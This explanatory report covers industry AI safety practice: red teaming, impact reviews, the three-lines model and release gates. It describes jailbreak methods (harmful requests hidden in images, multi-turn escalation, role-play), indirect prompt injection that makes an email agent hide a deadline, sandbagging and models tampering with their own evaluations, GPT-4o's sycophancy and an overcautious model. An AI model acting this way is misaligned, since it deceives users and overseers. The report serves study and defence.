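# Shared Industry Practices for Responsible AI: Red Teaming, Impact Reviews and the Limits of Voluntary Governance

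## Responsible AI practices and the sense in which they come first

Responsible AI practices are repeatable procedures by which a developer looks for, reduces and reports the harms its AI system could cause. They include attacking a system to find its weaknesses, writing down whom it might hurt, and holding back a release until someone has approved it. Companies adopted most of these procedures before any law required them. Most of the people who test a new system before its public release are its builders or outsiders they invited.

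Responsible AI practices matter most at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other firms build their products on those models, so a weakness in one model can appear in many products.

### The practices in one product

Suppose a company has trained its own language model and wants to sell it to secondary schools as a homework tutor. Pupils type questions, the tutor explains the answers, and teachers receive a weekly summary.

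Before launch the company runs a red-teaming exercise, a structured attempt to make the system fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. Testers pose as pupils. One pupil claims to be a teacher and asks for next week's exam answers. Another chats about chemistry for twenty turns and then asks how to make an explosive. A third is a fifteen-year-old who has stopped eating. The testers record what went wrong, engineers change the model, and the testers try again. Testers may be employees or outsiders. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) reports that OpenAI asked external experts to look for ways of misusing its image generator DALL·E 2 before releasing it in 2022.

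An impact review is a written assessment of whom a system may affect, how it may harm them, and what the developer will do about it. It can reveal harms that involve no attacker and no malfunction, which a red team looking for forbidden answers could miss. An AI tutor, for example, may lead pupils to stop attempting problems on their own, explain things less well to children who write in a second language, or reveal to a teacher in a weekly summary that a particular girl has been asking about pregnancy.

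The company also needs a release gate, because neither exercise stops anything by itself. A release gate is a point in production that a system may pass only after it has met a specified check or a named person has approved it. Here the rule might be that no school receives the tutor until the head of safety has signed the red-team report.

A safety framework, which applies to the model underneath the tutor, is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards required before training or release continues. If tests suggest that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the framework should already state which protections the company must have in place before proceeding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets out such a policy for a hypothetical developer in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), with sections on monitoring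 after release, independent external assessors and responsibility for risk inside the company. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight large developers and found public frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

The last practice is the system card, a document the developer publishes with a model to explain how it tested the model and what the tests found. A school deciding whether to buy the tutor would learn about the testing mainly from this document, which the seller wrote.

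When companies write such rules and apply them to themselves, they are self-regulating. Professions have tried this before, as biologists did after their 1975 conference at Asilomar. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, describes AI self-regulation as an arrangement in which the participating companies set the standards and rely on reputation, contracts and pressure between firms to enforce them. Its examples include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and individual companies' safety frameworks. The definition deliberately excludes any arrangement with accredited laboratories or independent auditors, even if the industry set it up.

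In the late 2010s, "responsible AI" mostly meant ethical principles, for example that AI should be fair, transparent or accountable. Organisations adopted these voluntarily, but they gave engineers little idea of what to test. Researchers soon proposed more practical tools, including model cards and datasheets, which are standard forms for describing a model or its training data. By 2022, companies were running organised red-team exercises, and in 2023 they began making joint public promises. The first company policies for extreme risks came from Anthropic and OpenAI that year and from Google DeepMind in 2024. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) treats the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023 and around the Seoul summit in 2024 as self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes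 the White House accord of September 2026 in the same terms.

### Two meanings of "first line"

People often call industry practice the "first line of defence" against harm from AI. The phrase has two meanings, with different implications for who checks whom.

Responsible AI practices come first in the everyday sense that the developer acts before a regulator, a court or an outside auditor does. This remains largely true even where a law exists. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them, for example by demanding information or recalling a model, until a year later. The EU also published a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains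 that a company that signs the code decides whether its model's risks are acceptable, using criteria it has written and justified. The company then sends its safety report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The regulator can object, but the company has already made its decision by then.

The second meaning comes from corporate risk management. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, publishes a scheme called the Three Lines Model, which divides responsibility for risk inside an organisation:

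- The first line delivers the product or service and manages the risks that come with it.
- The second line consists of specialists, in compliance or security for instance, who support the first line, monitor it and challenge it.
- The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board on whether the other two are doing their work.

In this scheme, "first" does not mean earliest. According to a footnote in the IIA's paper, the numbers should not be read as a sequence because "all roles operate concurrently". The IIA replaced that paper with a new statement in July 2026 but kept the basic division, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines* (Mims, 2026).

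At the tutor company, the first line would be the engineers who trained the model, the product team and the executive above them. The second would be the risk and legal staff. The third would be an auditor who asks whether the red-team exercise took place, whether anyone overrode the release gate, and whether the board knows. Schuett advises against giving the second-line job to the safety and ethics teams that many AI companies already have, because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

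So a developer can be first in time and have all three lines, or only one. This matters for red teaming, which has no fixed place in the scheme. The product team can test its own tutor, or the risk team can run the exercise. Schuett places it with the internal auditors, who can hire a red team to find what everybody else missed. The testers might type the same questions in each case, but different people would pick the targets and receive the report. If the product team runs the exercise, any bad findings go to a manager who has promised schools a September launch and can withhold them. If the auditors commission it, the findings go to the board.

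Calling the whole industry a "first line" hides this distinction. In the corporate sense, the phrase would describe companies where nobody but the builders checks their work. If it means only that the industry comes first in time, it could describe a company whether or not anyone inside it checks the builders.

Internal separation also has limits. Second-line staff are part of management and, in the IIA's words, "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Internal auditors are independent of management, but they still work for the company. Some teams also belong to both the first and second lines. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, a commentary on the 2026 revision, gives the example of an information security team, which designs and runs its own controls while also advising and challenging other teams. AI safety researchers can easily end up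 in the same position if they train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then judge whether the refusals hold.

There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk in any industry. Banks and other firms widely adopted the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and in a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. Schuett nonetheless found no high-quality study of whether it works. The closest evidence he cites is a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany, which suggested that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample is small, and the survey measures perceptions of internal audit, which is only one of the three lines. Critics add that second-line staff may see only what the first line chooses to show them, and that several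 layers of control can leave everyone assuming that someone else is responsible.

The case for separating these roles at AI companies therefore rests mostly on plausibility. The EU's Code nonetheless adopts a very similar division between day-to-day ownership of a risk, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight by the board. Under the Code, monitoring should be the responsibility of an executive who is not directly involved in the business that creates the risk. Company practice was uneven when the Future of Life Institute compared companies in November 2025, and the frameworks of Meta and xAI did not mention an internal or external audit function.

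### The case for starting with developers, and the case against

The main argument for relying on developers first is that they know the most and can act soonest. A school authority that wanted to test the tutor would have the finished product and perhaps a few weeks, while the company has the training data, every earlier version of the model and the people who built it. Evaluation also depends heavily on "elicitation", which means getting a model to show everything it can do. The best techniques differ between models, as Schuett and colleagues point out, so a standard test written by a government may make a model look less capable, and safer, than it is. They add that frontier developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, can give them unrestricted access to models, and have produced many of the safety methods now in use.

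The argument is stronger because developers can act sooner than courts or regulators. A developer can retrain a model or delay its launch before any pupil uses it, while a lawsuit normally begins after someone has been hurt. A developer can also change its tests the week a new kind of attack appears, whereas a detailed legal rule may be out of date soon after it takes effect. Schuett notes that outside auditors may lack context, that companies may be reluctant to share sensitive research with them, and that an audit usually covers a single point in time.

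The argument against relying on companies' own practices is about motives. The tutor company collects the subscription money if it launches in September, but much of the harm from a bad launch falls on pupils and their families. Schuett and colleagues expect market incentives to push developers to spend too little on safety, especially if companies believe that the winner of a race will take the whole market. Some of the resulting harms could be larger than the developer could ever pay for. Schuett and colleagues also argue on democratic grounds that elected governments should have a say over a technology likely to transform society, however careful the companies are.

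Self-interest can affect the findings of red teaming as well as the decision to release. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that the results depend heavily on who does the red teaming. It also argues that the exercise can be adjusted, because it starts from a threat model (an account of who might do what harm) that varies with the safety preferences behind it. On this view, red teaming can become "security theater", a display that reassures the public and policymakers. The paper explains persuasively how a company could get a comforting result, but it does not establish how often companies do.

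Even a scrupulous developer cannot easily prove that it has been scrupulous. *Beyond Training* rates three of the mechanisms it examines as structurally blocked under pure self-regulation, because a company's attestation means little unless a trusted third party backs it.

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that reputation gives companies some incentive to prevent harm, since a company that sells an AI tutor to schools will lose customers if the tutor hurts a child. This argument is fair for harms that are visible and easy to trace. It is much weaker for slow, widespread harms, such as pupils gradually learning less, and for disasters so large that the loss of customers comes too late to matter.

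The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Developers' advantages are a reason to let them design the tests and run them early, but a much weaker reason to let them alone decide whether the results are good enough. Schuett and colleagues take a similar position. They want laws to set broad principles, developers to work out how to meet them, and regulators and independent third parties to watch closely, because judging whether a safety practice is adequate is easier than inventing one.

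How far the developer's own check can be relied on in the meantime depends on three things. The first is which harms the practices detect and which they miss. The second is whether companies carry them out as promised, including when a rival is about to release first. The third is who finds out, and who can act, when a check fails or the testing itself does damage.

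## Red teaming before release: how it is done and what it can show

The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for staff who modelled Soviet behaviour, while a "blue team" represented the United States. As Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), computer security specialists later adopted the term for studying a system from an attacker's point of view. AI companies use it more loosely. Their red teams look for security holes, insults, dangerous advice and stereotypes, and some testers act as ordinary users rather than attackers.

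### An exercise from start to finish

Red teamers first choose which harms to look for. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team does this, drawing on more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. The team starts with a harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. At the company selling a homework tutor to schools, testers might start with a pupil's private messages reaching a classmate, then ask who could make that happen, on purpose or by accident, and through which part of the product.

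Microsoft's team narrows the list by asking what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot read encoded text needs no testing against encoded instructions. A model used to summarise patient records deserves more attention than the same model used to help a novelist.

The company then recruits testers and decides what access they get. They may use the product as a customer would, use a version without some safeguards, or receive the model's parameters, the internal numbers set by training. Access affects what the results mean, because testers who use the finished tutor are testing the model and its filters together, while testers with an unfiltered version learn what pupils could get if the filters failed. Time matters too. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers reported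 six or seven months of testing before release.

Much of the probing is low-tech. Microsoft's testers found that simple handwritten attacks often worked as well as computer-optimised ones, and sometimes better. One model that handles text and images usually refused harmful requests in text, but often complied when they were placed in an image. Testers also spread a request over several turns of conversation, or combine a weakness in the model with one in the surrounding software. In one video-processing product, the fault was an outdated software component, a kind of security flaw that predates generative AI.

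Other Microsoft operations involved no attacker. Testers posed as users in distress, or asked an image generator for pictures of people at work without stating anyone's gender. They sent each image prompt 50 times and counted the men and women shown, because a model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt.

Someone then has to grade the answers against a rubric, a written scale that defines what counts as a failure. For a question about explosives, the tutor's rubric might distinguish between a refusal, a general chemistry lesson and usable instructions. The company should write the rubric before testing starts, since otherwise it can choose one that the tutor passes after seeing the answers.

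Engineers then retrain the model, add a filter or remove a feature, and the testers attack again. Microsoft's team calls these rounds "break-fix cycles" and used them on the company's Phi-3 language models. The red team finds the faults, and the product teams repair them. Retesting has to cover more than the original fault, because a repair can cause new ones, such as overcaution. Feffer and colleagues cite research on overcautious models, including one that would not explain how to buy a can of Coke.

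The exercise ends with a report. Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions for red teams that doubles as a list of what the report should contain:

- which version of the system the team tested, and which safeguards were already in place
- how much risk the company had decided to accept
- what the exercise cost in time, money and computing power
- who is responsible for each repair, and how anyone will check that it worked
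- who may read the findings, and why the company is withholding anything.

They also want reports to name any significant risks the team knowingly left untested. A school choosing a tutor would probably find that more useful than a list of failed attacks.

### Anthropic's exercise of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large red-teaming exercises on language models. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a bad answer and produced data for training safer models. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

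The workers made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. They did not know which model they were facing. Each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model, given one sample conversation so that it would act as an assistant
- the same model given 14 sample conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless
- a filtered version, which wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
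- a version trained with reinforcement learning to write replies that the scoring model rated highly.

By the scoring model's ratings, larger versions trained with reinforcement learning were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other three types showed no clear trend with size. The filtered version was the hardest to attack overall, although the researchers thought this was partly because it gave evasive answers. The version with 14 sample conversations was no harder to attack than the plain model. This surprised the researchers, because sample conversations had made models less toxic in earlier work that used a fixed list of prompts. They suggested that those prompts may have been less adversarial than people in conversation.

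The exercise also had large gaps. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template to finish more tasks and earn more. The researchers found no attacks on the models' ability to write computer code, although the training data included code. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff found a class of attack missing from the published data, in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character.

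People also often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers re-graded each of 1,000 conversations. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between them and the original worker was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

### Employees, specialists, crowds and machines

A company's own staff have the best access to the product and can keep attacking it for months, but they work for the firm that wants to sell it. Feffer and colleagues suspect that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it often have no power to stop the release.

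Outside specialists bring knowledge that the company lacks. A crowdworker can tell whether a reply contains a slur, but usually not whether instructions for making a dangerous chemical would work. Microsoft's team found that language models were also unreliable at grading replies about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, and brought in experts for several operations.

Language and culture create a similar need. When the team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, protections trained only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, but the team could not say whether this would hold for languages with much less training text. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes an alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts through which Microsoft now recruits outside testers.

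Public competitions bring in many testers who try varied attacks. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in March and April 2025. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, carry out any of 44 harmful behaviours. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every target behaviour.

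A later contest tested a narrower kind of attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, participants had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without the user noticing. In one, they had to make an assistant sorting a user's email mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

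Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, and all 13 models failed at least sometimes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the study, which covers their own companies' models, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants. Talent was again concentrated in a few people. Of the five groups of attacks that worked across the widest range of scenarios with little change, four were each created by a single person. Gray Swan relaunched its contests in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

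When people in a crowd have limited time, they look for problems that are easy to find, so complicated risks can go completely untested. Feffer and colleagues saw this in the crowdsourced exercises they reviewed. Better prizes may not solve the problem. Open-ended instructions combined with generous resources might have helped, but none of those exercises gave a crowd both.

Automated testing, in which one model writes attacks and another grades the replies, is the cheapest way to run many tests. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT rewrites prompts, runs whole conversations and scores the results, so the team can try far more attacks than people could type and estimate how often a given failure occurs. But automated tests can miss harms that the data used to build them doesn't cover. A grader trained on examples of offensive chat may catch offensive chat but miss a polite reply that helps a pupil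 hide an eating disorder. Microsoft's team still relies on people to set priorities, define new kinds of harm and judge how a reply would feel to someone in distress.

### Little agreement on what counts as a failure

Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreed scope, method or form of reporting. Some exercises had a precise target, such as risks to national security, while others asked testers to find anything "harmful". Only three of the six led to published examples of the harmful behaviour. About two-thirds of the papers dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with harms that the researchers thought nobody would defend, such as leaking private data.

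Some parts of red teaming have become more uniform since then. Microsoft describes its attacks using public catalogues of hacking techniques, and Gray Swan has released the test environment from its 2026 contest for others to use. The EU's Code of Practice adds a safety report but sets no common standard for acceptable risk.

Grading has changed less. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to their automated grader. The review covers academic papers and may miss companies' own reports, so it is only indirect evidence about industry practice, though companies can use the same graders.

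Wan and colleagues then measured how much the choice of grader matters by running eight common graders on identical sets of answers. For 520 answers from one model, Meta's Llama 3, the share of attacks that succeeded was 1.9% according to one grader, 7.7% according to another, and 5.0% according to a researcher who labelled the same answers by hand. The two graders' results also differed on whether Llama 3 was safer than its predecessor, Llama 2.

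One cause was that the graders used different criteria. One counted any answer that was not a refusal, so an obvious joke could be counted as disinformation. Another had no category for misinformation, yet marked some refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs. Even with the same grader and scores, raising the pass mark lowered the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. The hand labels came from one person, so they serve as a comparison rather than as ground truth. Still, customers learn very little from a company's reported 2% failure rate if the company doesn't name its grader.

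### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers put 1,000 questions to the homework tutor and it fails on none of them. Let *p* be the true chance that it fails on any one question. If the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

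For 1,000 clean tests that is 0.3%. If the tutor's true failure rate were higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate could be far lower than 0.3%, or even zero, but 1,000 tests cannot establish that. At 0.3%, the tutor would fail about 30,000 times in 10 million uses.

| Clean independent tests | Upper bound on failure rate (95%) | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
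|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

The company would need about 30 million clean tests to bring the last column down to a single failure. Every change to the model, including a repair, produces a new system, so the count has to start again. Rerunning the old prompts adds little evidence if engineers used them to train the repair.

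The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. One of the graders Wan and colleagues tested missed 21 of the 48 answers the human had marked as harmful. If a grader misses failures at that rate, 1,000 tests with no detected failures give a bound of about 0.53%.

Independence between tests is another strong assumption. A company may learn little more from a thousand prompts built from 50 templates than from 50 tests, and 50 tests without a failure leave an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate.

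The tests also have to resemble the way people will use the product. Pupils will photograph worksheets, switch languages halfway through a sentence and ask about things no tester thought of. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that engineers cannot anticipate, let alone test, every use of a general-purpose model. Differences between tests and real use can also make a system look worse than it is. Red teamers try harder to cause trouble than most pupils, so their success rate may be well above the failure rate in ordinary lessons. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as measures of security in real use, partly because participants could see the agent's whole conversation before attacking, which a real attacker rarely can.

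Determined attackers pose a deeper problem because they search for weak spots rather than picking prompts at random, and they can keep trying. The most robust model in the 2026 contest had an attack success rate of 0.5%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000.

Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so its weaknesses were concentrated in some scenarios and absent or undiscovered in others. But successful attacks on every model kept accumulating roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. When the researchers replayed the 44 attacks collected against Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Attackers can also share what works, so a failure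 rate measured before release may not last.

### When a model recognises the test

Red teaming before release assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers. But a model may notice signs of a test, such as an implausible story or a made-up company, and behave better. It may also underperform on purpose to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. If the model does either, more tests of the same kind would not help, because they would show only how it acts when a situation looks like a test.

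Testers have mainly caught this behaviour by reading the reasoning that many models write out before answering. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, credits these written traces with much of what researchers know about sandbagging. It adds that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems evaluating those same models, so a model with bad aims might have been able to tamper with its own evaluation.

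If a model can reason without writing it down, testers lose much of this evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release testing that many of the properties that let people catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A clean result is therefore harder to interpret than it used to be, because testers have less evidence to distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well because it has noticed the test.

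Testers also have less time for each model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators struggling with the pace of development and the cost of computing power. The article appeared in the same month that models under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

### Finding faults and proving safety

Many practitioners would say that red teaming is meant to find a system's faults, not to prove that it is safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft contrast it with safety benchmarks, which help compare models by running them through the same fixed questions. A red team can discover new harms that benchmarks don't measure because nobody has defined them yet. They also say that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete".

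The reply is correct about what red teaming can do. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, and in all of them testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. One reproducible failure is solid evidence that a system can fail, even if the team ran only a few tests.

But if red teaming cannot prove safety, the head of safety at the tutor company cannot treat a clean report as sufficient grounds for release, although this is a common use of red teaming. Feffer and colleagues worry that companies use it as a stamp of approval and give few details of what testers found or engineers repaired. None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold its model. That figure needs some caution, because the researchers found their cases through public reports, and a company that shelves a model has little reason to publish a report.

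Red teaming can also measure how much effort an attack takes. Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow this aim from computer security, where defenders try to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time expert testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work would probably deter a fifteen-year-old who wants the tutor to write something obscene, but it would not deter a group that wants help with a weapon and has months to spend.

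## Impact reviews: looking for unintended consequences

Companies use impact reviews to look for harms from ordinary use of a system, as well as from mistakes and misuse. Red-team findings can inform a review, but most of the work is imagining consequences and writing them down.

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes consequences that nobody wanted from consequences that nobody expected. A developer can foresee a harm, not want it, and go ahead anyway. The paper cites critics who argue that calling such harms "unintended" helps developers avoid blame. An impact review can only help with harms that somebody could have foreseen.

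### A health chatbot goes through the form

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a 17-page form that the company wrote for its own product teams and then released for others to use. Suppose a start-up fills it in for a phone app chatbot that gives adults health advice. Users describe a symptom, and the chatbot tells them whether to treat it at home, see a pharmacist, book a doctor or call an ambulance.

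The team starts by describing the product, its purpose, and the places and languages in which people will use it. Listing the languages can reveal a gap early. A *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* completed for a chatbot pilot at Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, lists spoken English for the pilot and fluent spoken Māori only as a future possibility.

Next the team lists the intended uses, stating who will use the chatbot, for what and where. For example, an adult at home might use it to decide whether a new symptom needs a doctor, or a person with diabetes might ask it what to eat while ill. The team then answers the next set of questions separately for each use, starting with whether a chatbot is a good way to solve the problem.

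It then lists everyone the use could affect, with the possible benefits and harms for each. Many of these people will never open the app. A clinic receptionist may get more calls. Patients in an emergency department may wait longer if the chatbot sends too many healthy people there. A user may type her husband's symptoms into an app he never agreed to use.

The team also identifies groups who might get worse service, such as people with dark skin if the chatbot only has information on how a rash looks on pale skin. It rates the maturity of the technology, the difficulty of the task and the unpredictability of the setting. Microsoft offers five descriptions of human oversight, ranging from staff only responding to system alerts to a person approving every action before it happens. A chatbot that answers at night with no nurse watching is close to the alerts-only end.

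The section on adverse impact covers known limitations, unsupported uses, predictable failures and misuse. The team also checks three triggers for a "sensitive use": effects on someone's legal position or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. The health chatbot meets the injury trigger. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* would require an internal team to report it for additional oversight. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* explains that staff then gather the facts and look to similar past cases for guidance, and that a specialist working group takes the cases they cannot settle.

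After describing the data it needs, the team gathers the harms into one table and proposes a safeguard for each. Part of the start-up's table might look like this:

| Possible harm | Who suffers it | Proposed safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot mistakes a heart attack for indigestion | The user | Fixed emergency rules for chest pain | Users who describe the pain in unusual words |
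| It sends too many healthy people to hospital | Other patients and hospital staff | Compare its referrals with hospital records and adjust the advice | Longer waits until the records arrive |
| A parent uses it for a baby | The baby | Ask the patient's age first and refer young babies to a doctor | Parents who enter their own age |
| It gives worse advice in Spanish | Spanish speakers | Delay the Spanish version until bilingual nurses have tested it | Regional expressions the nurses did not test |

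The last column is an addition. Microsoft tells teams to discuss unmitigated harms with their reviewers, but its summary table has no place to record how likely or severe a harm is, how much risk remains, or who accepts it. At a minimum, the manager in charge confirms that the assessment is complete. Each reviewer can also confirm that people with different expertise worked on it. Neither statement requires a judgment about safety, so a reviewer could truthfully sign both while thinking the chatbot is too dangerous to sell.

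The international standards body ISO (2025) publishes a broader guide, ISO/IEC 42005:2025, for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Its 39 pages cover what reviews contain and how to manage them, including responsibilities, approval, monitoring and thresholds for sensitive uses. It is guidance, so the start-up would still choose its own thresholds.

### A harm the team would find, and one it would probably miss

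The example of the baby in the table shows the form working well. The start-up designed its chatbot for adults, so a list of product features would not mention babies. But on the form, the team has to describe unsupported uses and misuse, and it is easy to picture a worried parent using the chatbot at night. In the final draft of its standard, ISO (2025) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as unintended use that can result from the readily predictable behaviour of intended users. Advice to rest and drink plenty of fluids may be fine for a feverish adult but dangerous for a six-week-old baby, and the company could have the chatbot ask the patient's age at very little expense.

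Suppose that six months after launch the start-up retrains the chatbot to be friendlier, using users' ratings of its answers. A man writes that he feels fine and suspects he doesn't need his blood-pressure tablets. The old version would have told him to speak to his doctor before stopping them. The new version praises him for listening to his body, and he gives the answer five stars.

A very careful team might think of this, but little in the form would prompt it. The question about failures focuses on false positives and false negatives, such as a missed heart attack, rather than a gradual change in the chatbot's manner. Microsoft asks teams to update the assessment at least once a year, when they add intended uses, and before a new release stage. A friendlier tone may not count as a new use or release stage. ISO's draft has a wider list of reasons to consider a new assessment, including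 changes to a system's data or performance, and recommends doing it before making the change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing an update to the model on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier, shorter explanation, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

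During training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

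Before release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding and general conversation. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that malicious users could cause, but also included questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users.

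None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But the company had not made any of that work part of its release process. In Do and colleagues' terms, the harm was unintended but anticipated.

The test results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they described a problem with tone and style rather than sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the positive response from trial users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

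The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on ratings of the same kind, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on the test.

OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

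This account comes entirely from OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly the testers objected, but it is unusually candid about a decision that went wrong. It also shows why a list of intended uses needs regular revision. OpenAI said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A review done then might have given those users little attention.

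### Canada's compulsory score

The Canadian federal government requires its departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients. The assessment uses a fixed formula to decide how much scrutiny a system needs. A department would have to complete an assessment if it used a health chatbot to help decide claims for sickness benefit, but the start-up selling the chatbot would not.

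The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. Let *R* be the risk score and *M* the score for safeguards. The current score is then:

- *R*, if *M* is below 80% of its maximum, which means below 61.6 points
- 0.85 × *R*, if *M* is 80% of its maximum or more.

The department expresses the result as a percentage of 169. Scores up to 25% put a project at Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV.

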